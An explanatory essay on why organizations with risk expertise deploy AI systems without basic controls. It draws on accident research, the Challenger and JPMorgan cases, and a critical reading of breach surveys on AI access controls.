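# Why organizations with strong risk expertise still deploy AI carelessly

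## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Organizations that handle hazardous or sensitive things usually employ people to work out what could go wrong. Banks have risk departments, software companies have security engineers, and consulting firms sell advice on both subjects. These organizations now run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots that answer questions from company documents, models that write code, and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In several disclosed cases, the organization put an AI system into use without a protection that its own specialists would call basic, such as a login. The cases come from consultancies, large technology companies and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

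Somebody in each of these organizations knew better, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Risk expertise, meaning staff, procedures and experience for finding and controlling hazards, may not reach the people who build the AI system, or may reach them and change nothing. Organizations had this problem before AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares past disasters with current AI practice. It describes how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors ran, and it collapsed. Kroll and colleagues see the same pattern in Chernobyl, Bhopal and other catastrophes, where people knew about the hazard beforehand but social, political and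 economic pressures kept them from acting on it. Because they picked famous disasters, their comparison cannot show how often organizations ignore a known hazard without a disaster following.

### What counts as careless deployment

It is easy to call any organization careless after an accident, so the term needs a definition that excludes some cases. Careless deployment means putting an AI system into use without a control that the organization already knows about and requires for comparable systems.

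One example is access control, a check on who or what may read, change or run something. A company deploys AI carelessly if it makes staff log in to the payroll system but lets anyone with a link use a chatbot that can read payroll files. If the chatbot required a login and a thief used a stolen password, the company had bad luck or perhaps a weak control, but the control wasn't missing. The company also wasn't careless if an attacker manipulated the model in a way that nobody had yet described, because it knew of no control to apply. The definition doesn't depend on harm, so deploying the open chatbot is equally careless whether or not an outsider ever finds it.

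Evidence that an organization requires a control elsewhere is often the hardest to get. A consultancy's published advice proves that its people know about a control, but only an internal policy, an admission or a comparable system with the control in place proves that the firm requires it of its own teams. This evidence is worth seeking because it helps separate fair excuses from unfair ones. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) points out that an emerging technology has no mature safety standard, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. The lack of a standard is a reasonable excuse for uncertainty about how much testing a model with new abilities needs, but not for leaving out a login that the organization requires on its other systems.

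### How a large organization controls technology risk

Organizations commonly divide risk management using the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional association. The IIA published the current version in July 2026 among its *Statements of Position* (2026). The accounting firm CRI describes the three lines in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. The first line is the managers and operating staff, who are responsible for the risk and handle it through everyday controls. For an AI system, that includes the team that builds it. The second line is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who check independently whether the other two are doing their jobs.

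Security governance is the set of rules, reviews and approvals that decide what may be connected, who may use it and who answers for it. Most of it depends on the second line. Earlier versions of the model named IT security as a second-line function, alongside compliance and financial control. A 2020 revision dropped the list and described the second line by what it provides. Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model* welcomed the change because smaller firms may have no such departments. But the looser wording also lets a company truthfully say that it has a second line when nobody has settled whether the security team looks at AI experiments.

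Challenge is also weaker than a veto. A reviewer can stop a launch only with the right decision rights, the settled authority to pause, stop or restart an activity, and each organization assigns these itself. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power among the symptoms they see in AI companies. Auditors face a different limit because they cannot be independent of management and also take on its responsibilities, as the Chartered IIA, the British and Irish professional body, explains in *New lines*. They may advise the team that builds a chatbot, but if they start running its controls, someone else has to audit those controls.

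The arrangement works only if the three groups share information, and in many organizations they do not. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which 9% reported a mature effort to coordinate these functions, while 60% of organizations had not started or had barely begun. Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey, sells audit software and so has a commercial interest in finding that few organizations coordinate well.

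An invented example shows how a project can get past all three lines. An insurer's claims department wants a chatbot that finds past decisions on similar claims. Four developers build a prototype in three weeks. To save time, they give it one account that can read every claim file, including medical reports, and they leave out the staff login because only a dozen managers will see the demonstration. Every other internal tool requires a login and shows staff only the files they need for their jobs. The managers like the chatbot and share the link, and a month later 900 people use it. The developers, who are the first line, knew the rule and meant to follow it later.

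The second line has little chance to review the chatbot. Security review at this company starts when someone buys software or registers a new application, and the developers have done neither because the chatbot is officially an experiment. The privacy office hears about it and asks whether claim data will leave the company. It will not, so the office raises no objection, and the claims director takes this as approval of the whole project. The auditors choose what to examine from the register of applications, which doesn't include the chatbot. This year they examine the old claims system and find it in good order.

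### Three proposed causes

The first explanation people usually give is speed. Production pressure is pressure from schedules, rivals or targets that makes safety work look like delay. Barkett and colleagues argue that it gradually reverses the burden of proof, until the people urging caution have to show that a launch is unsafe. Kroll and colleagues describe a more mundane effect, in which a team that is running late makes up the time by reducing the safety margin. Their example is the submarine USS *Scorpion*. Under Cold War pressure to get it back into service, the US Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul, and the submarine was later lost.

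A second possible explanation is diffuse ownership, where several teams share responsibility for a system and none is clearly in charge of its safety. At the insurer, the developers, the privacy office and the claims director shared responsibility. They could all have overlooked the login for that reason, even if nobody was in a hurry.

The remaining proposal is that AI teams work outside security governance. Their projects have a budget and a manager's approval but don't go through the same reviews as other software. Kroll and colleagues report that developers who believed machine learning was an entirely new kind of software engineering widely abandoned requirements engineering, the practice of writing down beforehand what a system must do. This makes the proposal plausible, but it doesn't show that the same developers skipped security reviews.

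People easily confuse this third cause with shadow AI, AI tools that staff use without the organization's approval or knowledge. A claims handler who pastes a medical report into a public chatbot from a personal account is using shadow AI. The insurer's own chatbot isn't shadow AI, because a director wanted it and paid for it. Blocking public chatbots or offering staff an approved one might stop the claims handler from doing this, but it wouldn't affect the director's project.

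All three causes can operate at once, and any of them can lead to a missing login, but they should leave different records. If speed was the cause, the records should show that somebody knew the control was missing and went ahead because of a deadline or a competitor. If ownership was diffuse, they should show that several people each sincerely thought another team was responsible for the control. If AI work sits outside governance, there should be no review record at all, and the same omissions should appear in AI projects that had no deadline. There are also competing explanations, including that leaders weighed the risk and thought it worth taking.

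### Four ideas from accident research

In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiries into major disasters and asked why so many people had missed what was coming. He called this a failure of foresight. The retrospective *Barry Turner* recounts that he found an "incubation period" before each disaster, often years long, in which events that contradicted the organization's beliefs about danger piled up unnoticed. People were busy with a different problem, dismissed complaints from outsiders, followed outdated rules, or did not want to think about the worst case. Turner half-joked that an organization holds together because the people in charge have settled on a shared set of things to ignore. He also warned against judging those people too harshly in hindsight. His account needs a small adjustment to fit careless AI deployment, where the organization knows the relevant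 safety control well but doesn't notice that a particular system lacks it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later described two related problems. In normalization of deviance, repeated departures from a safety standard come to look acceptable because no disaster has followed. In structural secrecy, division of labor and reporting lines keep warnings from those who could act on them, even though nobody is hiding anything.

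The American sociologist Charles Perrow based his theory of accidents on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where four failures combined. The operators could easily have handled any one of them. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, traces such accidents to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways nobody anticipated. Tight coupling means there is little slack or time to stop one failure from setting off the next. A system with both will sooner or later have an accident even if everyone does their job well, and Perrow calls such accidents "normal" in that sense, even if they are rare.

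Perrow's theory is a poor excuse for leaving out a login, because he calls only system accidents "normal". Far more often, a component fails and somebody could have prevented it, which is why he excludes Bhopal and Chernobyl from his theory. He blames many of the preventable accidents on production pressure, investigations that stop at the operator, and firms that can pass the cost of risk to the public. One of his examples is a large reinsurer, a company whose whole business is risk. It found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully, so it hired more traders and cut its property inspectors. The inspectors signed up riskier buildings and more buildings burned, but the trading gains more than covered the losses.

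The psychologist James Reason developed the Swiss cheese model, the picture of failure that safety managers know best. *Human error* (2000) compares an organization's defenses to slices of cheese whose holes open, close and move, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and senior managers create, sometimes years earlier and sometimes through decisions that were sensible at the time. Leaving the login off the insurer's chatbot was an active failure. The rule that security review begins with a purchase or a registration was a latent condition, and Reason's practical point is that an organization can find and fix latent conditions before they cause harm. Kroll and colleagues object that the model treats failures as random,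 even though a system's structure determines where they occur. This is a fair criticism of the image of moving holes, but it applies less to Reason's overall account, because he traces latent conditions to decisions made at the top of the organization.

Other researchers looked for organizations that would be expected to have had disasters but had not. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this work at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, and that Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The staff trained constantly, watched one another's work and, in an emergency, let whoever knew most make the decisions, regardless of rank. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe reduce the lessons to five habits for ordinary companies: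 preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, attention to day-to-day operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise. Roberts concedes that most of this research picks organizations already thought to be reliable. Without comparable organizations that failed, it is hard to tell which habits made these organizations reliable.

### Where Perrow and the high-reliability school disagree

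Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree mainly about whether good organization can prevent accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. Perrow thinks it can only make them rarer, and would abandon or redesign the systems with the most catastrophic potential. The high-reliability researchers answer that aircraft carriers and air traffic control towers have run for years with almost no disasters, so good organization must be working. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) are less sure that the record settles the dispute, because a long list of near misses with no accidental detonation could mean either that the country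 was lucky or that the safeguards worked.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that the high-reliability lessons apply well to other organizations. The organizations in the original studies had stable, well-understood technology, and safety was close to being their purpose. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. A company that competes on new products has neither advantage, which is a serious problem for applying these habits to AI.

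The two schools also disagree about who should decide in a crisis. Perrow argues that tight coupling requires central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system, while complexity requires local discretion, because only the operators can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. He doubts that an organization can have both. The high-reliability researchers say the organizations they watched did, by letting expertise rather than rank determine who decided when things got busy. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor can only call the landing off, which is nearly always safe. The same is true of taking the insurer's chatbot offline, but it may not be true of stopping an AI agent halfway through a change to a live database.

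The two sides also disagree about redundancy. The high-reliability school thinks its organizations stay safe partly because of backups and double checks, whereas Perrow and Sagan think that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. Leveson and colleagues take a sensible middle position, that duplication protects against parts that fail at random and independently but does little about a mistake in the design. A second security reviewer at the insurer would catch what the first happened to overlook, but neither would have seen the chatbot, because both would have been waiting for the same registration form.

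## How experts came to accept danger: Challenger and JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger*, although its engineers had known for about five years that hot gas was damaging seals in the booster rockets. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new risk model, although its own reviewers knew that staff ran it by copying numbers between spreadsheets. Both organizations had experts. JPMorgan, the largest bank holding company in the United States, had a reputation for quality risk management, according to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*. Investigators later obtained internal memos, emails and testimony from both organizations, which show in some detail how people who had identified a danger came to accept it.

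### Five years of damaged seals

Each shuttle flew with two solid-fuel boosters built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments and kept hot gas from escaping. Every joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring as backup. NASA still classed the seal as Criticality 1, its category for parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. By design, hot gas was never supposed to erode the rings, so any erosion meant the joint wasn't working as intended.

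Engineers first saw O-ring erosion after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. By January 1986 they had found it on primary O-rings in 14 of 24 missions, as Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues recount in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023). The problem was getting worse. Nine of the last ten flights before the accident had erosion, and most of those nine also showed signs of leaking gas. Engineers had found damage on secondary O-rings too.

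Diane Vaughan reconstructed these years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and developed from them the idea of normalization of deviance. She found that the engineers and managers responsible for the joint repeated the same sequence. They saw a sign of danger, formally recorded that the risk had gone up, studied the damage, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew. When it came back safely, they expected to see the damage they had just accepted, and they judged the next flight against that expectation instead of the original design.

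The reasoning at each step could sound reasonable. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would keep sealing until the erosion reached a full radius, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought they were misusing the term. He argued that if a bridge beam that should never crack has cracked a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because its builders evidently don't understand what is happening to it.

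In 1985, after gas had burned through a primary ring and reached the secondary one, NASA made the seal a formal launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until somebody fixed the joint or signed a waiver. Managers signed a waiver for every flight that followed. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, even suggested that NASA treat the matter as closed, arguing that it didn't endanger the shuttle and that nobody would solve it soon. The second is a strange reason to close a safety problem, but it makes sense if the people involved already believed the first.

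### The night before the launch

In a teleconference with NASA managers on the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching the next morning. The forecast was about −1 °C. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the engineers feared that the rings would not move quickly enough to seal the joint. The coldest previous launch, at about 12 °C, had some of the worst leakage they had seen, and they had too few tests to know how the rings behaved at lower temperatures.

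NASA's managers asked for evidence that the cold had caused the leaks. The engineers had trouble providing it, partly because seals had also leaked on a flight in warm weather. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break, overruled their engineers while NASA was off the line, and came back and recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died.

The Challenger launch decision is the clearest known case of the reversed burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues describe. The reversal was so damaging because the O-rings had not been tested below 12 °C. Under NASA's normal rule, a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly, so the lack of tests would have been a reason to wait. That night the engineers had to show that the hardware would fail, and the missing tests became a reason to go ahead, without anyone having to dispute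 the facts about the O-rings.

Better evidence was available than the engineers presented. They had mostly looked at the flights with damage, and among those the link with temperature was weak. The presidential commission added the flights without damage and found that all four of the coldest launches had damage in the type of joint that failed, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. So the experts also made an ordinary technical mistake, which someone might have had time to catch if the launch had been delayed by a day.

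### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

NASA's managers followed the rules, and they put the erosion and their reasons for accepting it on record. Many people concluded that the managers understood the danger and took a chance to protect the schedule. Sociologists call this the "amoral calculator" view, in which decision-makers break a safety rule when they calculate that the benefits outweigh the costs. Vaughan expected to find something like it when she began her research. She first thought the waivers were evidence of rule-breaking, then learned that waiving a constraint was an official NASA procedure, with forms and reviews.

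A manager who coldly compared the consequences would also have waited for a warmer day. Another delay would have embarrassed NASA a little more, since it had already postponed the flight several times. Losing a shuttle and its crew on live television would stop the whole program, as it did.

Sedlar and colleagues quote one of the managers responsible for the boosters, who said after the accident that NASA had accepted and even expected erosion, so it no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. He said the launch on January 28 carried "essentially the same risk" as the earlier ones. Although he had every reason to say this after the accident, the waivers and flight reviews from before it are consistent with his account.

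Vaughan's argument is convincing for the years of accepted erosion but explains less about the teleconference. Barkett and colleagues write that the engineers and managers who authorized the launch sincerely believed it was safe. That may well be true, but the engineers who argued against the launch plainly disagreed. Thiokol's managers heard a specific warning from their own specialists and overruled it. Vaughan's answer is that both sides shared a professional standard under which numbers counted for more than judgment, and that the engineers' case looked weak by that standard even to some of the people making it. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out that Thiokol's managers were also thinking about a large customer.

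Heavier penalties might deter a manager who knowingly gambles with other people's lives, but they would do little to deter one who believes, because of forms, test results and 24 safe flights, that there is no gamble.

### Columbia, seventeen years later

NASA reorganized its safety work after 1986 and redesigned the joint. On February 1, 2003, it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, to another hazard it had known about. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and punctured the leading edge of a wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry.

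The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that tanks had shed foam on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA had at first treated this as an in-flight anomaly. Only months before the accident, it downgraded a foam loss to an "action item", which did not have to delay the next flight. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing and did not get them. The board observed that engineers again had to prove the situation was unsafe, when they should have been able to demand proof that it was safe. It concluded that the organizational causes of the *Challenger* accident remained.

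This is strong evidence that NASA had fixed the seal but still had the habit of accepting danger. It is weaker as a test of Vaughan's theory, because Vaughan worked with the board and was the main author of its chapter comparing the two accidents. An investigator unfamiliar with normalization of deviance might have put more weight on budget cuts or the difficulty of inspecting a wing in orbit, both of which the board also discussed.

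Some evidence comes from flights that ended well. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study by Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley (2013), who charted the anomalies that NASA reported on each shuttle mission. NASA reported many more on early missions than on those shortly before each disaster. Dillon and her coauthors think that staff had stopped reporting familiar problems rather than solved them. Real repairs could equally explain the decline, so the totals alone don't show which happened, but two of the anomalies, seal erosion and foam loss, certainly hadn't gone away.

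### JPMorgan changes its risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The bank had intended the portfolio as protection against a recession. By late 2011 the portfolio tied up a lot of capital because new international rules, known as Basel 2.5, had increased its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate how much capital a bank must hold.

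Senior managers told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The simple way was to sell positions, but that would have meant taking losses, so the traders bought offsetting positions instead. As they did, the portfolio's net size tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion, according to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In January 2013, the bank's own task force had traced the loss to the same decision. *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss* summarizes the task force's finding as a misguided attempt to cut risk-weighted assets while keeping the unit profitable.

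The growing portfolio soon reached another limit, this one on its value at risk (VaR). VaR is an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose over a set period, usually a day, at a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, a one-day VaR of $67 million means the owner should expect to lose more than $67 million on about one trading day in twenty.

In January 2012 the CIO went over its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, approved a temporary increase. The CIO was also waiting for approval of a new VaR model, which it expected to produce lower numbers, and its staff pressed the bank's Model Review Group to finish quickly. The group approved the model at the end of January.

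It did so knowing that the model had problems. *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the task force's description of a series of spreadsheets in which staff had to copy and paste data by hand from one to the next. The reviewers noticed this and asked the CIO to automate the process and fix another significant flaw, but approved the model anyway. The CIO never automated the process. The task force thought that pressure for a quick answer may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the flaws.

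### How the spreadsheet halved the risk

After the losses, the reviewers looked again and found an error in a formula. The model needed to know how much certain market rates moved from day to day. One of them was the hazard rate, the likelihood of default that a credit derivative's price implies. The modeler had intended to take the change in the rate and divide it by the average of the old and new rates:

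relative change = (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

The spreadsheet divided by the sum instead:

relative change = (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum halved every result. Suppose a hazard rate rose from 2% to 3%. The average is 2.5%, so the correct relative change is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. The spreadsheet would have given 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Halving every change also halves the measured volatility, which lowers VaR. The task force said the error had probably muted volatility by a factor of two and lowered the VaR.

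For the first quarter of 2012, the new model gave the CIO a VaR of $67 million. When JPMorgan went back to the old method in May, the figure for the same quarter was $129 million, as GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported. These two figures cannot show how much of the drop came from the mistake in the formula, because the models used different methods and the CIO had expected the new one to give a lower figure even if it worked perfectly.

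Even an accurate VaR might not have prevented the losses. Daily VaR estimates losses on bad days in ordinary markets, not losses over several months in positions too large to sell. According to the Senate subcommittee, another JPMorgan risk measure indicated in early 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year, but a senior risk manager in the CIO dismissed the result as "garbage". The subcommittee put the actual losses at $6.2 billion or more. It also counted over 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits in the first four months of 2012.

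### Two accounts of the same loss

The task force and the Senate subcommittee agree on most of these events but disagree about how innocent the bank's conduct was. The task force described poor judgment, weak controls and a failure to escalate problems to senior management and the board. It mildly criticized Dimon for not testing what his subordinates told him. The subcommittee accused the bank of disregarding risk, hiding losses and misinforming investors and regulators. It found that traders had valued their positions at unusually favorable prices, which made the early losses look smaller.

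There are good reasons not to rely on the bank's version alone. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force's opinion of Dimon matched the one he already had of himself. A committee of the bank's outside directors reviewed the work with its own lawyers and agreed with it, but JPMorgan Chase warned in a footnote to its *Form 8-K* (2013), the filing that announced both reports, that regulators might take a different view of the facts. The Senate subcommittee had subpoena power and no stake in the bank's reputation, although a bad example was useful to senators who were then arguing for tighter trading rules.

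If the subcommittee is right about the valuations, JPMorgan is a less pure case of normalization of deviance than *Challenger*, because someone who disguises a loss knows it exists. The Model Review Group is a better match for Vaughan's managers. Its members found a defect, wrote it down, attached a condition and approved the model, all within the official procedure. But NASA took years to get used to eroded O-rings, whereas JPMorgan accepted its defective model within weeks. That left little time for anyone to become desensitized, so production pressure explains the approval better than habit does.

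### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from research on such failures: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. All four affected both organizations, but in different forms and to different degrees.

Production pressure at NASA came from a growing launch schedule. The agency flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned fifteen for 1986, and *Challenger* was already late. At JPMorgan, the pressure on the Chief Investment Office came from capital and profit targets, and then from a risk limit it had broken. NASA's managers could not change the cold forecast, so they argued about what it meant, but the office could get back under its limit without selling anything by changing how the bank measured risk.

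Past success was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. *Challenger* followed 24 flights without a lost shuttle. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, a risk no space agency would knowingly accept, the chance of completing all 24 safely would have been about 38% (0.96^24), so NASA could easily have had that record by luck. More than half of those flights also came back with damaged seals. At JPMorgan, the reassurance came from profits. The credit portfolio had earned about $1 billion in 2009, and it made roughly $400 million in late 2011 when American Airlines went bankrupt. Such profits are even weaker evidence of safety, because a portfolio that takes large risks will also tend to have some very good years.

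Structural secrecy was severe at NASA. Kroll and colleagues treat *Challenger* as a failure to bring together what scattered teams at the agency and its contractors knew. The presidential commission found that the officials who gave the final approval did not know Thiokol had first recommended against launching. The managers below them considered the question settled at their own level, and NASA's rules did not require them to report settled questions upward. At JPMorgan, the CIO's risk committee met infrequently, and its regular members all came from inside the CIO. The unit's finance chief had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's finance chief. These arrangements would have kept bad news inside the unit even if every trader had been honest. Some may not have been, so it is hard to say how much the structure contributed.

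The two cases differ most in how independent oversight eroded. NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch, as Barkett and colleagues note, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. JPMorgan had a separate group of reviewers with the authority to reject the model, but they approved it even though they had found the problem. The authority to refuse is therefore not enough if the people who hold it think refusing is unreasonable or expect to lose the argument. Conditional approval also depends on follow-up, and nobody checked whether the CIO had met the conditions until after the losses.

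The bank's remedies suggest that other checks were weak too. JPMorgan Chase announced that the board's risk committee would receive more systematic reports on model approvals and breached limits, and would have to agree to the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer. The internal audit department would get staff with risk expertise and audit the risk management function more systematically. In the terms of the Three Lines Model, internal audit (the third line) had not been examining risk management (the second line) closely enough. The Senate subcommittee found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had received reports of the breached limits but had not investigated them.

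Both organizations took their experts seriously enough to hear from them before acting. Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns late at night to the people who could stop the launch, and JPMorgan's reviewers inspected the model before the Chief Investment Office used it. Both decisions went against what the experts had found, but the paperwork showed that a review had taken place, so anyone who later checked only for that would have been satisfied.

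### How common is this?

Sedlar and colleagues checked whether researchers had found the same process in other dangerous industries. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers after removing duplicates, and kept 33, which covered fields such as aviation, healthcare, oil and gas, and nuclear power. They then collected every passage that discussed normalization of deviance and sorted them by theme. The main themes were the normalization of risk, production pressure, organizational culture and the absence of bad consequences. This list is close to Vaughan's original one.

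The review is good evidence that specialists in many industries find the concept useful and describe it in similar ways. It does not support the stronger claim made by Barkett and colleagues, who cite it as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined. Most of the literature was conceptual, applying or developing the idea without measuring anything, so the reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies. They also searched for papers by the name of the theory and used existing theory to guide their first round of sorting. If a researcher looked for normalization of deviance in a hospital and found poor training or broken equipment instead, the resulting paper would be unlikely to appear among the 33 in the review.

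Sedlar and colleagues excluded finance because people may have different motives for breaking rules, and face different consequences, when nobody's physical safety is at stake. The evidence for the JPMorgan case therefore has to come from investigations of the loss itself. For the same reason, Sedlar and colleagues' findings may not apply to most office software, including most chatbots.

The larger difficulty is that this kind of research usually starts from an accident, which also limits the comparison of disasters by Kroll and colleagues. A great many organizations may accept small departures from a standard and never have a disaster. Hospitals, refineries and banks tolerate broken rules every day, and some of those rules are probably unnecessary, so ignoring them is harmless or even sensible. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their historical cases, which they chose for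 their thorough records. Organizations that have not had a disaster seldom let anyone see such records. JPMorgan would probably have kept its spreadsheets private if the trades had made money.

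## What surveys of breaches and security leaders show

Unlike accident investigations, surveys cover hundreds of organizations and ask each a few questions. Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked companies how they control their AI systems, and many of the answers suggest poor control. But the percentages are less reliable than they seem. The most widely quoted ones come from a study that includes only organizations that had already had a breach, so it has the same weakness as the accident research.

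### IBM's study of 602 breached organizations

IBM funds and publishes a yearly study of data breaches, analyzing interviews conducted by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The latest edition covers 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). Ponemon held 3,558 interviews across 17 industries and 16 countries and regions, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full study.

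The study's main figures on AI do not all describe the same group of organizations:

| Finding | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% | All breached organizations |
| Lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% | Those with such an incident |
| Used access controls on AI models and data | No figure | 40% | All breached organizations |
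| Had no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% | All breached organizations |
| Had a strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% | Unclear |
| Coordinated governance and security teams | Not asked | 19% | Unclear |

The 68% combines the 35% of organizations that had no AI policy with the 33% that were still writing one, as Emerging Europe points out. A year earlier the figures were 41% and 22%, so the share with no policy fell, but so did the share with a finished one. The 68% is not a count of careless deployments, because an organization with no AI policy may still make staff log in to its chatbot under its ordinary security rules.

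The approval figure depends on wording. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) describes it as a requirement for IT approval before deployment, while Emerging Europe describes it as "strict approval processes". An organization with a lax process might report having the first but not the second.

It is also unclear which organizations these percentages cover. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) reports one figure from the same list of controls only for organizations that already had an AI policy: 34% of them regularly audited for unapproved AI. If the other figures on the list have the same base, the 38% with an approval process are 38% of the 32% with a finished policy, or about 12% of the sample. The 19% that coordinated their governance and security teams would be about 6% of the sample. IBM and the trade press describe both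 the 38% and the 19% as shares of organizations in general.

The narrower reading would make the situation look worse but the decline less certain. A fall from 45% to 38% would probably be real between two random samples of 600, but it could easily be chance between about 220 organizations one year and 190 the next. Ponemon also picks different organizations each year, so the surveys can't show that any particular company dropped its approval process.

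The coordination question let respondents select several answers. Organizations that did not select this one may still coordinate the two teams, or may not have thought it worth mentioning. The result is consistent with the IIA's description of poor coordination between risk, audit and compliance functions, but it is weak evidence on its own.

Ponemon chose the organizations by judgment instead of at random, relied on what they said about themselves, and did not test whether those that declined to take part were different. IBM sells identity and encryption products, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies lack access controls. Ponemon thinks its sample leans toward organizations with mature privacy and security programs. If it is right, this bias makes the study more relevant here, because many of the controls were missing at organizations that take security fairly seriously.

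### Why the 92% does not establish a cause

About 126 organizations in the 2026 sample had an AI incident, and 92% of them, or about 116, lacked proper access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The missing controls may have led to the incidents, but the 92% figure isn't enough to establish that because it leaves out the organizations that had no AI incident. If nearly all of those lacked the controls too, the controls made little difference.

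Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparable firms have an AI incident and, as in IBM's study, 92 of those 100 lack the controls.

If 90% of all the firms lack the controls:

- risk without controls = 92 ÷ 900 = 10.2%
- risk with controls = 8 ÷ 100 = 8%
- relative risk = 10.2 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.3

If 60% of all the firms lack them:

- risk without controls = 92 ÷ 600 = 15.3%
- risk with controls = 8 ÷ 400 = 2%
- relative risk = 15.3 ÷ 2 ≈ 7.7

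The same 92% is therefore compatible with either a slight or a very large increase in risk. If *p* is the share of all firms without the controls, the relative risk is (0.92 ÷ *p*) ÷ (0.08 ÷ (1 − *p*)), regardless of the total number of incidents. At *p* = 0.92 the relative risk is 1, meaning firms with and without the controls have incidents equally often.

IBM reports that only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data, which suggests that *p* is about 60% and the relative risk is near 7.7. But the two survey questions may not measure the same thing. Emerging Europe says proper controls include multifactor authentication and access that depends on a person's role. A firm with one shared password could therefore count as using access controls in one question and as lacking proper ones in the other. If half of the 40% were firms like that, *p* would be 80% and the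 relative risk about 2.9. Hindsight could also affect the answers, since people whose AI system has just been attacked have an obvious reason to say that its controls were not proper.

Even a true relative risk of 7.7 would not prove that the missing controls caused the incidents, because firms that skip a login may be hasty in other ways. The most common types of AI incident were cloud misconfigurations and compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces, at 27% each, and a login on the model would not necessarily have stopped either. The survey could also understate the danger of weak controls. In 2025, 8% of organizations did not know whether their AI had been compromised, and these may have been mostly firms with weak controls.

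There are good reasons, independent of this survey, to require a login on a system that can read confidential files. But IBM's figures can't show how much of the recent rise in AI incidents came from missing logins. To measure that, researchers would need data on firms that had no breach, data on how much AI each firm used, and records of each firm's controls from before any incident.

### More assessment, less approval

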